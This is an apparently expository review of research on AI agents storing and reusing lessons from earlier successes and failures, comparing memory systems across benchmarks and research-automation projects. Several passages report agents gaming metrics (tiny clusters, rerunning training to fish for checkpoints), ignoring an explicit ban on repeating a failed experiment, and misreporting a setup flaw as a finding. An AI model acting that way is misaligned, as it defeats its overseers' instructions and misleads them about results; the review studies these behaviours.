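GPT-5-mini attempted 244 tasks in eight universes, once each, and was told whether it had succeeded. After each attempt, it wrote a short analysis and a guideline with a trigger and an action. The agent then attempted 76 test tasks from two other universes, three times each. For each test task, GPT-5.2 picked the 20 lessons that looked most useful. Execution tasks require a series of actions, such as changing appointments, and search tasks require finding information. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

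| Lessons | Execution | Search | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.1 | 53.6 | 48.3 |
| From successes only | 52.1 | 47.6 | 49.9 |
| From failures only | 50.0 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| From both | 51.4 | 60.7 | 56.1 |

Lessons from failures did better only on the search tasks, where the agent succeeded in 57 of 84 runs with them and in 40 of 84 with lessons from successes. On execution tasks, lessons from successes were ahead by 3 runs out of 144, a negligible difference. The last column gives the two groups of tasks equal weight, although there were only 28 search tasks and 48 execution tasks. Allard and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that lessons from failures help with searching because they rule out unproductive strategies, whereas lessons from successes supply sequences of actions to repeat.

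A lesson from one failure can help with a different task. While rescheduling an event, the agent created a new one but left the original in the calendar. It then stored a rule to delete the original after creating the new event. Later, it had to replace several wine tastings with events under another name. It cited the rule each time and deleted every original.

The agent's diagnosis was weaker after another failed task. It blamed its attempt to send an email to people's names instead of their addresses, but it had corrected that mistake during the run and sent the email, so the task probably failed for another reason. The advice to look up addresses first is still good, and it applies in every universe.

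The lessons mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 percentage points for execution and 10.6 for search, while the share it solved at least once rose less.

### Why the results differ

Other experiments give mixed results on whether failures or successes are the better source of lessons. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged lessons from many runs into one document of instructions. For spreadsheet tasks, it started from a weak draft the model had written from general knowledge. With Qwen3.5-35B, lessons from failures improved the average score by 15.2 points and lessons from successes by 5.7. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, failures gave the smaller gain, 6.8 points compared with 17.0 for successes. In mathematics, failures were generally the better source for both models.

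Yin and colleagues classified single decisions rather than whole runs. Their system stores a lesson only if it makes a good decision sufficiently more likely or a bad one sufficiently less likely. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent succeeded on 61.2% of held-out AlfWorld tasks without memory, 83.8% with corrections of bad decisions, 86.8% with lessons from good decisions and 96.3% with both. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that lessons from failures did little on the same benchmark with the same model.

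In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, the lessons also came from parts of runs, and GPT-5.5 had to find and use the right tools for 720 requests. It found 81.0% of the tools it needed with lessons from failures and 78.7% with lessons from successes. With lessons from successes, more of its tool calls were correct (56.2% against 49.0%) and it needed fewer turns. Its final answers were about equally accurate with either set of lessons (71.0% and 72.2%), and more accurate than without memory (68.1%). *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that failed runs were the better source for crafting and science tasks, and that using both failed and successful runs was best.

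| Experiment | Source of the lessons | What the lesson writer knew | Better source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Failures on tasks the model had failed three times, successes on tasks it had solved three times | Not the verdict | Successes |
| Allard and colleagues | One attempt at each training task | The verdict | Failures for search, neither for execution |
| Ni and colleagues | Whole runs | The verdict and, for failures, the right answer | Depends on the model and the task |
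| Yin and colleagues | Single decisions | Feedback from the environment | Successes, slightly |
| *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* | Parts of runs | Error messages, but not the right answer | No clear difference in accuracy |

Task difficulty probably explains much of this. GPT-5-mini solved about half of the Gaia2 tasks, so many of its failures may have come from a single mistake, such as leaving the old event in the calendar. Correcting that mistake would then be enough to complete the task. A model that fails a task every time may be making several mistakes, and a lesson about one of them doesn't show it how to finish.

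A variation by Allard and colleagues also suggests that task difficulty matters. They let the agent use its growing store of lessons while it was still working through the training tasks, as the agents of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did. The agent did better on the training tasks (59.9% instead of 53.8% for search), but its average score on test tasks fell from 56.1% to 50.7%. The researchers suggest that an agent with some guidance avoids common mistakes and makes only unusual ones, so its later lessons don't cover the mistakes an agent is most likely to make on new tasks. A sequence of tasks that a model always fails could have a similar effect.

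Knowing whether an attempt succeeded also matters. When Allard and colleagues hid the verdicts, the agent judged its own result correctly only 70% of the time, and the test score fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, still above the 48.3% without lessons. Verdicts helped the agents of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues less, so hiding them can't account for the whole disagreement. The error analyst used by Ni and colleagues had much better information. It could inspect the files, compare the output with the right answer and test a possible fix, and it discarded any failure it couldn't explain.

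How lessons are chosen seems to matter less. On Gaia2, the best random selection scored 53.8% and selection by text similarity scored 53.3%, two or three points below GPT-5.2's choices. With 76 test tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

The benchmark matters more. All Gaia2 universes have the same tools, and many of the lessons learned there are about how those tools work. On τ²-bench, where the agent also has to deal with a customer, Allard and colleagues' method raised success only from 36.7% to 38.0%. On the telecom tasks, which produced the bad rule about transferring calls, success fell from 30.0% to 28.3%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also found little transfer on their corrected version of this benchmark, so the two experiments roughly agree here.

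### Lessons that apply at only one moment

ReasoningBank, Evo-Harness and the method of Allard and colleagues choose lessons before a task starts and leave them in the prompt until it ends. This is a problem for many lessons from failures because they apply only at certain steps. For example, "If repeated searches return nothing relevant, change the query" is useful during a run of bad searches. At any other step, the agent has to recognize that the advice doesn't apply, and may fail to.

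*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop. An agent using ACE, which keeps a list of separate lessons, had learned several rules for recovering from bad searches. On a later task, it found a product that matched the request but, with those rules still in its prompt, kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

The researchers then removed all lessons about failures from ACE's list. On held-out tasks, the average WebShop score rose from 0.335 to 0.391 out of 1. On Mind2Web Replay, in which an agent retraces recorded visits to websites, the share of steps completed rose from 56.2% to 64.3%. So the harm from lessons that didn't fit a task outweighed the benefit of the rest.

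Sentry is a separate program that monitors the agent and shows it a lesson only when the matching failure occurs. It works in five steps.

1. It checks whether the agent's next action is in a valid format. If not, it sends the action back for correction.
2. If the action is valid, a model reads the last five steps and looks for a failure, such as repeating a search, making plans without acting, or assuming something that the page doesn't show.
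3. If it finds one, it labels the failure and retrieves at most five lessons of the same kind, preferably with the same labels.
4. It adds these lessons and a description of the failure to the agent's prompt.
5. After ten more steps, a model judges whether the agent has stopped making the mistake and resumed useful work. Only then does Sentry store a new lesson.

The model in the last step doesn't receive the task's score. One lesson from WebShop is to change one part of a query that keeps returning the same irrelevant page. Another is to buy the product on the page if it meets the requirements, instead of starting another search.

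The system from Yin and colleagues also retrieves lessons that match the agent's current situation and available actions, but it doesn't wait for a failure to do so.

### How much the timing helps

Ji and colleagues built Sentry's store on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others, using Qwen3.5-9B for both the agent and Sentry. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Version | WebShop score | Mind2Web Replay, share completed |
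| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| ACE | 0.335 | 0.562 |
| Sentry without stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Sentry with a fixed store | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Fixed store, also kept in the prompt | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Sentry, still adding lessons | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The third and fourth rows show that lessons from earlier failures can help on new tasks. Both versions detect failures and give general advice, and they differ only in the stored lessons. The next row isolates the effect of timing. In that version, the agent still received matching lessons after each failure, but it also had the whole list in its prompt throughout. Its scores dropped on both benchmarks but stayed above those without stored lessons, so constant exposure removed only part of the benefit.

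Unlike the lessons of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, each of Sentry's lessons describes both a failure and a correction that apparently worked. Sentry's result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that agents learn little from failures alone.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of Sentry's advice directly, using 200 moments at which Sentry had detected a failure in reasoning or progress. They continued each run twice from the same point, once with the advice and once without. The agent got past the failure in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101. But in another test, on 100 WebShop tasks, a version of Sentry that gave advice at every check scored 0.136, lower than the 0.170 the agent scored alone.

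The main comparison with four other monitoring systems started from an empty store, and Sentry did better than all four on each benchmark. On AppWorld, it raised the share of tests passed from 25.6% to 38.5%, while the best competitor reached 27.6%. On a set of 50 software bugs, it raised the share fixed from 20% to 30%, while the best competitor reached 24%. Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

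The gain on WebShop is less impressive than it looks, because WebShop gives partial credit for imperfect purchases. An agent that often buys nothing can therefore raise its score a great deal just by buying something. In that comparison, the agent alone bought something in 23 of 100 tasks, and with Sentry it did so in 79, but purchases that met every requirement rose only from 6 to 14. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, purchases rose from 28 to 92 and perfect ones from 7 to 12. A stronger agent that reliably finishes its tasks would probably gain less.

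Sentry's judgments are also imperfect. Two members of the research team checked 200 excerpts and, in 86.0% of them, agreed with its decision on whether to intervene. In 99 cases, a model had judged whether the agent recovered, and they agreed with the model in 81.8% of those. Some lessons in the store therefore come from corrections that did not work.

Timing may also matter for detailed records of successful work. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short summary of a related bug fix at the start of each of 99 coding tasks. Their system showed the agent the record of the actual edits only after it failed a test, then removed the record after one showing. The agent fixed 27.6% of the bugs this way, compared with 25.3% when it got the record as soon as it began editing and 24.9% when the record stayed in the prompt after the first failed test. It fixed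 26.9% with the summary alone and 24.9% without any memory. None of the differences from 27.6% is statistically significant, even over three runs, and adding the record to the summary raised the rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

Good timing may not be enough for lessons to help the strongest models. In single runs of the same tasks, the two best of five models did worse with every form of memory that Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues tried than without it. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The researchers think a summary helps a weaker agent get oriented but distracts one that would have found the bug by itself. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) addresses this problem by training a separate model to decide during a task whether to give the agent a reminder.

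## Do lessons carry over between research projects?

Unlike a household chore or a web task, which usually takes minutes and ends in success or failure, a research project rarely has a clear end. The agent looks for the best solution it can find before its time or money runs out, so a lesson may improve the final solution or only help the agent reach the same one sooner.

Runs also take much more time and compute. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Amazon whose experiments took 9 to 19 hours each on several GPUs. An agent that can do only a few such runs will rarely repeat one to see whether the result was luck.

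Noise can mislead agents even when they have plenty of computing time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. Both agents reran nearly identical training, which could make a method look better than it was by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its technique didn't help. A newer model, Fable 5.1, probably knew the published technique from its training data, but gave up trying to implement it after several negative experiments. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had stored their results as lessons, a later agent would have kept a useless method and avoided one that works.

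### Matched runs with and without earlier projects

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether agents benefit from their earlier projects. Each agent works through sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, normally with 30 minutes per task. One version continues in the same session, keeping its conversation, code, files and results from earlier tasks. The other starts every task in a new session with an empty workspace. The model, data and time limit are the same for both. The comparison excludes the first task in each sequence, leaving 32 tasks per agent.

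The tasks come from nine families:

- three sequences of artificial classification problems
- one sequence in which the agent has to recover an equation from noisy data
- three sequences of forecasting tasks, on electricity and road traffic
- two sequences of prediction tasks on real tables of data

Tasks in a family have something in common, but solving one doesn't solve the next. The fourth equation in the equation sequence also has an asymmetric term as a trap, so an agent that assumes the symmetry of the earlier equations will go wrong.

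Qin and colleagues convert every result to a score from 0 to 1 and report differences in hundredths, which they call points. They compare the agent's first valid solution, its final solution, and how quickly it made progress. For the last of these, they take the best hidden test score the agent has reached at each moment and average it over the whole time budget:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*B*</sup> *r*<sub>best</sub>(*t*) d*t*

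Here *B* is the time budget and *r*<sub>best</sub>(*t*) is the highest score among the solutions submitted by time *t*, or 0 if the agent hasn't yet submitted a valid one. The integral is the area under the curve of *r*<sub>best</sub>(*t*). The agent never sees these scores, so it can't optimize for them.

Suppose an agent with 30 minutes submits a solution worth 0.70 after 6 minutes and one worth 0.80 after 18. Its curve is at 0 for the first 6 minutes, 0.70 for the next 12 and 0.80 for the last 12, so *U* = (0.70 × 12 + 0.80 × 12)/30 = 0.60. An agent that submits only the better solution, after 15 minutes, gets 0.80 × 15/30 = 0.40. Both finish with equally good solutions, but their *U* differs by 0.20 because much of the measure depends on how soon an agent has anything valid to submit.

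### An early lead that mostly disappears

The table shows how many points better each agent did when it kept its earlier work. The second column gives the average number of minutes to the first valid solution, with and without that work.

| Agent | Minutes to first solution | First solution | Speed of progress | Final solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
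| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents made faster progress with their earlier work than without it, but their average lead shrank from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 15.7 at the halfway point, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. Excluding Sonnet, the average score at the deadline was slightly lower with earlier work than without it.

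The three smaller gains in speed are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain in speed varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain itself.

The gains come almost entirely from an earlier start. Kimi K3 had its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its earlier work. A solution worth about 70 points, held for an extra 9.2 of the 30 minutes, adds about 21 points to the speed measure, which is Kimi's whole gain. The same calculation explains most of the other agents' gains. When Qin and colleagues started each curve at the first valid solution, only Sonnet kept a clear advantage, of 6.6 points, and no agent had an advantage when they also subtracted that solution's score. So earlier projects helped agents get started, but there is no sign that they made agents better at improving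 a solution.

Most of Sonnet's 7.6-point gain in final solutions, an apparent exception, comes from two of the nine families: the equations (+41.2) and one of the electricity sequences (+18.5). The average gain across the other seven was only about 1.2 points.

More capable agents may gain less from keeping their earlier work. Of the five agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best final solutions without it, and keeping it made their final solutions slightly worse. Qin and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task on one of the artificial sequences. With more time, its gains in speed and in the final solution shrank, because an agent without the earlier work could catch up. Its gain on the first solution grew, perhaps because it had learned more from the longer earlier tasks.

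A longer history doesn't necessarily help more. GPT-5.4 attempted the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points better than a fresh agent's, but its final solution was slightly worse each time. After six earlier tasks, its speed of progress was 31 points lower. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Lessons or just continuity?

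An agent that continues in the same session can reuse its earlier code as well as its lessons. On one electricity task, Sonnet recognized the structure of the previous task and reused its whole forecasting program, refitting it to the new data and dropping a component that no longer helped. Its first solution had a test error of 0.532, while the fresh agent started at 0.625 and finished at 0.596. Sonnet clearly benefited from its experience, but it mainly carried over working code. ReASearch's lessons file may also have given a second run its head start mainly by carrying over working code.

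Qin and colleagues therefore tested written lessons separately, on one of the electricity sequences. Every task began in a new session, and only a set of "insight cards" could carry over. Each card contained an agent's claim from an earlier experiment, the evidence, the agent's confidence, where the claim applies, what to do, and when the advice fails. One group of agents received matched cards, from earlier tasks in the same sequence, a second received the same number of shuffled cards, from unrelated sequences, and a third received none.

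The table shows the advantage of matched cards, in points, averaged over four tasks.

| Agent | First solution, against shuffled | Speed, against shuffled | Final solution, against shuffled | Final solution, against no cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 | +14.7 |
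| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

Matched cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution but slowed their progress. Sonnet had a worse first solution with them but progressed faster. Whether the cards matched made little difference to the final solutions. Compared with having no cards, Sonnet did 14.7 points better with matched cards and 14.9 points better with shuffled ones. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points.

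Zhao, Wang and colleagues' web agents also did about as well with irrelevant lessons. The shuffled cards may still have helped, though. In the one published example, they came from other forecasting tasks, on weekly health figures and daily exchange rates, so they may have included good general advice on forecasting. The runs without cards may also have been unlucky. Either way, the result weakens the evidence from Sonnet's 18.5-point gain in the main experiment, which came from the same electricity sequence. If cards about unrelated tasks can produce most of such a gain, the gain is weak evidence that Sonnet learned anything specific from the earlier tasks.

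A solar-power task shows how relevant cards can help. The matched cards suggested a seasonal pattern plus a linear correction. The agent wrote that it was not assuming this would transfer, checked the new data, and found that the strongest repeating pattern was 288 steps long instead of 96. It kept the general approach but changed the pattern length. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with shuffled cards. By the end, the gap had narrowed, with errors of 0.41 and 0.48.

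On another task, Sonnet read 21 matched cards and wrongly concluded that they described "this exact dataset". They described a different set of measurements in the same format, so the earlier ranking of models no longer applied. Sonnet built the kind of model listed as the best so far and had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, but its final error was 0.588. With shuffled cards, it took 21.4 minutes to get a valid solution but explored more widely, and its final error was 0.543. With no cards, the final error was 0.538.

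### A sound lesson that reduced exploration

A correct lesson can also make an agent too cautious. In the first of three competitions, Opus 5 started a large comparison of five models before it had saved any solution, and it had nothing to submit when the deadline passed. It diagnosed the mistake correctly and wrote a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning, and to limit the size of later experiments.

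In the next competition, the agent with the rule trained one modest model on part of the data, made only two valid submissions, and finished with a score of 0.978 out of 1. The fresh agent made eight valid submissions and finished with 0.998, using a combination of 11 neural networks. Over the two later competitions, the agent with the rule made 4 valid submissions and the fresh agent made 15. The rule was a good response to the failure, but it did not cover how much of the remaining time to give to better ideas.

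The agent with the rule scored 85.4 points lower on the speed measure, which is possible only if it had no valid solution for most of its time. Its rule had called for a quick submission. Qin and colleagues note that other work was competing for the same computer during this sequence, which probably caused the delay and may also have limited the number of experiments. The change in strategy is visible in the agent's actions, but how much it hurt the results is uncertain.

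### Facts about the software carry over best

The agents in these experiments mostly gained time before their first valid solution, and one reason was probably that they made fewer mistakes with the software. When Sonnet kept its earlier work, the share of its attempts that failed fell from 30.7% to 7.7%, and Kimi's fell from 11.4% to 1.8%. (GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 1.7% to 8.3%, so this doesn't hold for every agent.)

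*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of lesson within single projects. It used AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that, like MARS, build a tree of programs for machine-learning competitions. When a program crashes, these agents use the error only when trying to repair that program, so the same mistake recurs in other branches of the tree. In AIDE, 46% of programs ran into a bug that the agent had already met in the same run.

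Their remedy is a shared list of bugs. It works in three steps.

1. When a program crashes, the system reduces the error message to a short record of the error and the code that caused it.
2. If another attempt gets past the error, the system adds what worked.
3. Before the agent writes any new program, it reads the list of banned code and working replacements.

One entry bans an outdated option in a popular library and gives the current alternative. The system also abandons a branch after a timeout instead of retrying it.

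Au and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on nine competitions, running each ten times. Repeated bugs in AIDE fell from 46% to 7.8% of programs. All 90 runs produced a valid submission, compared with 73 before, and the number of gold medals (a score in the top 10% of human entrants) rose from 22 to 38. ML-Master's gold medals rose from 18 to 29. These gains are less general than they look from the totals, because one competition apparently accounts for 10 of AIDE's 16 additional golds and 10 of ML-Master's 11. On that competition, each agent went from no medals to a medal in all ten runs.

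The typical AIDE run with the shared list got a valid submission from its first program, while runs without the list typically took six more steps. Au and colleagues say this is because the agent knew the software's limits before it wrote any code. The list therefore seems to have already had entries when a run started, which would mean at least some of these lessons carried over from earlier runs.

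Lessons about fixing crashes caused by library code are easy to get right. The crash identifies the faulty code, the next run shows whether the replacement works, and the same fix applies to every program that uses that version of the library. A lesson that one type of model forecasts better than another is harder to get right, because no crash reveals a mistake, one more run doesn't show whether the lesson is true, and it may not hold in another project.

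A record of a crash is much less useful if it omits the cause. When Au and colleagues added a mechanism that pushed ML-Master to tune its parameters more, the agent adopted a tuning method that crashed. Its memory marked the program as buggy but did not record why, so the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

### Records of what did not work

Most research notes also have to cover failures of method, which are harder to describe than a crash. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) proposes a strict format for recording these failures. After an attempt ends, a separate curator agent reads the code, output and notes and writes one short record. Using an agent that did not make the attempt is meant to reduce the chance of a failure being described as a near miss.

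The curator must classify the failure from fixed lists, much as SAGE must assign a fault to the method or the design. The curator records whether the implementation, method or hypothesis failed; whether the failure is local, general or limited to certain conditions; and how strong the evidence is. It also recommends an alternative. Before the next experiment, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and explain why.

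Wang first tested this on retries, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38 scientific programming tasks. The "Self-debug" agent had three attempts in total and saw its earlier code and error messages.

| Method | Tasks solved | Length of the notes, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 12 | None |
| Plain retry | 12 | None |
| Retry with one record | 14 | 296 |
| Self-debug | 17 | 1,109 |
| Retry with one record of three failures | 18 | 795 |

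The differences are small. With the record of three failures, the agent solved one more task than with self-debugging, but it also had a fourth attempt, which might have been enough to solve the extra task. The notes are shorter, but writing them takes tokens too, and the method used about 101,000 tokens per task in total, compared with 56,000 for self-debugging.

Still, such a record can help, as in one case where an agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. The agent tried three versions of the same type of neural network, changing the batch size, the training schedule and the number of layers, and each ran out of time on an ordinary processor. Working from the raw error messages, it kept adjusting a design that was too slow. The curator treated the three attempts as one failed approach and recommended simple linear regression, which passed.

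To test transfer, Wang had agents simulate a set of equations in which a water-like current interacts with waves. The agents first ran many trial simulations, which produced 43 negative and 15 positive records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had up to three rounds to answer each of three new questions about the same equations. It answered none without records, one with the positive records, and all three with the negative records alone or both kinds.

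The negative records contained more than failures. One question involved a bore, a steep moving front that makes a simulation unstable unless the program smooths it. According to the relevant record, the amount of smoothing that is safe for gentle waves is far too weak for a bore. The record also included an amount that works, which the agent noted had already passed on "the EXACT same bore" as in its own task. The agent was therefore reusing a known solution, so the result doesn't show that knowing what fails is enough.

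A harder test used another set of equations, in which the waves behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of four tasks without records and two with a selection of positive and negative records from the original equations. With records from trials on the new equations, it solved three. With both the old and new records, it again solved three, but failed a task it had solved with the old records alone. On another task, the old records led it to use a numerical method that is unstable for the new equations. Wang reports only one outcome per task and set of records, so any of these differences could be luck. The results fit the pattern on other tasks, where lessons from a similar setting help more than lessons from a different one.

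### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Most of these tests last a few hours, but Chandran and colleagues ran agents for twelve weeks, completing more than 220 experiments on two book recommendation systems. They used Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch method, in which a model repeatedly edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change if the score improves. Both systems had a file of instructions and findings that carried over from one run to the next.

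On the faster system, where an experiment took less than an hour, the file contained a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting, and an instruction not to test this again. The agent still tried 100 epochs at least six times over several runs, arguing that the circumstances had changed, and every attempt failed. On the slower system, agents wasted about five experiments on settings they had already recorded as failures.

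Chandran and colleagues attribute this partly to limited context and a lack of lasting memory. But those can't explain the 100-epoch tests, because the ban was in the agent's instructions and the agent found reasons to ignore it. Wang's rule that an agent must explain why it rejects a record would make such decisions easier to spot, but an agent that can rationalize a repeat can probably also write a plausible reason for rejecting the record. Some failed experiments are worth repeating with a different model or more data, as shown by the lessons that Qin and colleagues' agents applied too broadly.

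Agents also got stuck, as in one run on the cheaper system where five experiments in a row changed the main score by no more than 0.008. On the expensive system, the researchers added a second agent that suggested a new direction in a few sentences, but only if the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. After one stall, it wrote that the problem was the input data rather than the model and recommended describing each book by what people buy along with it. Over the next three experiments, the share of cases in which the top six recommendations included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

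The system deletes this advice as soon as the score improves, so a suggestion that helped once doesn't become a permanent rule. The best model later reached 6.90% on its best day and averaged 6.18% over 11 days, compared with 3.79% for a version that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks. The project had reached at most 5.48% before the researchers added the second agent. But they added it partway through instead of running versions with and without it side by side, so some of the later gain may come from having run more experiments. None of the stages they compare isolates the effect of the saved findings.

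A long series of failures produced one finding that human researchers did use. The cheaper system sorted books into nested groups, and the agent's main score measured how similar the books in a group were. The agent found that it could raise this score by creating many tiny groups, which were useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues added measures of genre and group size, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three targets together. It kept optimizing and never questioned the targets. The researchers concluded that the conflict between the targets was structural and solved it by adding a separate processing step after the model. The agent could not have done this because it was allowed to change only the model's settings and architecture.

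### Knowing which result matters

An agent can pass on only what it recognizes as important. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to measure what other models could do, but set the limit on their output too low. In 22% of the runs, the models could not return an answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about their abilities instead of a flaw in its setup. A later agent that read only this report would conclude that the models can't do the task, when the right lesson is to raise the limit and run the experiment again.

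## Checking a reflection against the record

A wrong reflection usually reads as well as a right one. To tell them apart, a person or a second model has to compare the reflection with the record and, for some claims, run a new test. A full check has five steps.

1. Split the reflection into claims of fact (what happened), cause (why the trial failed) and scope (where the lesson applies).
2. Find the recorded evidence for each claim.
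3. List other causes that would have left the same evidence.
4. Run the cheapest test whose result depends on which cause is right.
5. Measure whether later trials go better with the lesson than without it.

The first three steps need only reading, so a bad claim may fail before anyone pays for a new run.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the claims | What kind of evidence each claim needs | Whether any claim is true |
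| Find the evidence | Whether an event occurred | Whether the event caused the failure |
| List rival causes | That the record fits more than one cause | Which cause is right, and whether the list includes it |
| Run a test | Which of the listed causes are wrong | Whether the same cause is at work in other tasks |
| Measure later results | Whether the lesson helps on the tasks tested | Whether its explanation is true |

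### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent trains a neural network to sort photographs into ten classes and tests it on 1,000 photographs from each class. It tries learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. Every run ends with an accuracy of exactly 0.612, or 6,120 right answers out of 10,000. The agent writes, "Learning rate too high. For networks of this kind, start below 0.0001."

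The factual claim is that six runs, each with a different learning rate, all scored 0.612. The causal claim is that the rates were too high, and the claim about scope is that this holds for networks of this kind.

The scores match the results files. The settings files list six different learning rates, but these are the rates the agent requested, and the training code may not have used them. The causal claim fits the record poorly. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's weights, and the highest rate listed is 300 times the lowest. Six runs that really differed this much would almost never get the same number of photographs right. Six runs of one network also can't support a rule about a whole kind of network.

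At least three other causes would explain identical scores:

- The setting never reaches the training code. The settings file might call it "learning_rate" while the code looks for "lr", finds nothing and uses a default.
- Each run trains a new network, but the evaluation script loads the same old one every time.
- Each run resumes from a network that has already finished training, so no steps remain.

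The existing record can make one of these explanations more likely. An ignored setting gives identical scores only if the runs also use the same random seed. If the logs list six different seeds, the evaluation script is a more likely cause.

One more run, with a learning rate of zero and fresh random weights, would test the reflection using little compute. At zero, training can't change the weights, so the network should do no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of about 0.10 with ten equally common classes. Another 0.612 would contradict the reflection, because a rate of zero can't be too high and an untrained network can't be right 61% of the time. The weights need to be fresh because a network that was already trained would keep its accuracy at a rate of zero, even if the setting worked.

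The run doesn't have to finish, either. If accuracy reaches 0.35 after one pass through the data, the weights are changing, so the code is ignoring the zero. If the script reports 0.612 before any training, it is probably evaluating an old network.

To find out which of the rival causes is right, the agent can print the rate that the training code uses at its first step and compare the six saved networks. If the printed rate is always 0.001, the setting isn't reaching the training code. If the saved networks differ, training did respond to the setting and the fault is in the evaluation. Another full run that ended at 0.612 would not show which cause is right.

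A score near 0.10 would show that the setting takes effect at zero, but it would not confirm the reflection. The agent would still have to explain the six identical scores. The code might, for instance, replace every positive rate with the same fixed rate.

If the printed rate is the same in every run, the corrected lesson is that this version of the script reads "lr", and that the agent should print the rate in use before comparing runs. The agent can then repeat the six runs and test for the first time whether the learning rate matters. When SAGE's metric stuck at 0.9784, checking whether its changes had reached the measurement would also have taken less work than redesigning the experiment.

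### What a link to the source can settle

An agent can look for the recorded evidence only if it can get from the lesson to the record. WikiTrace, the system presented in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, stores every past run in three linked layers:

- the raw run, with every action, response and piece of the agent's reasoning left unchanged
- a summary, in which a model explains why the run succeeded or failed and gives an observation in support of each point
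- up to three lessons, each giving a piece of advice and its conditions, along with the source run and its outcome

The system never merges, edits or deletes lessons, so some contradict each other. At the start of a new task, the agent receives every lesson and a list of the three past runs most similar to the task. The runs and summaries are stored in files that the agent can search but not change.

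The agent's instructions are to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or disagrees with another lesson, and to open it again whenever an action fails. According to the instructions, the model that wrote the summaries was told only whether each run had succeeded, so it had to guess why a run failed, and "only the raw turns are certain."

Such a link could have exposed an error in a rule that ExpeL wrote in the same experiments. According to the rule, an AlfWorld task that involves a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp or in the agent's hand. In one of the rule's source runs, the lamp was on and a pencil lay beside it from turn 4, but the task ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked the pencil up, so having the object beside the lit lamp was not enough. An agent with the rule later switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the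 task done and failed, though it had solved the same task without memory.

The link is enough here because the rule is about when the simulator ends a task, and the record shows that. A claim about cause is harder to check because the record can show that an agent opened ten drawers before it ran out of steps, but not that it would have succeeded if it had started with the shelves.

In a crafting task, an agent had two conflicting lessons about whether a procedure worked. The negative lesson came from a failed run and the positive one from a successful run. The agent opened the record of the successful run, saw the procedure work, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to the runs followed the negative lesson and failed. One observed success refutes a claim that something is impossible, whatever caused the earlier failure.

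### When agents follow the links, and what they gain

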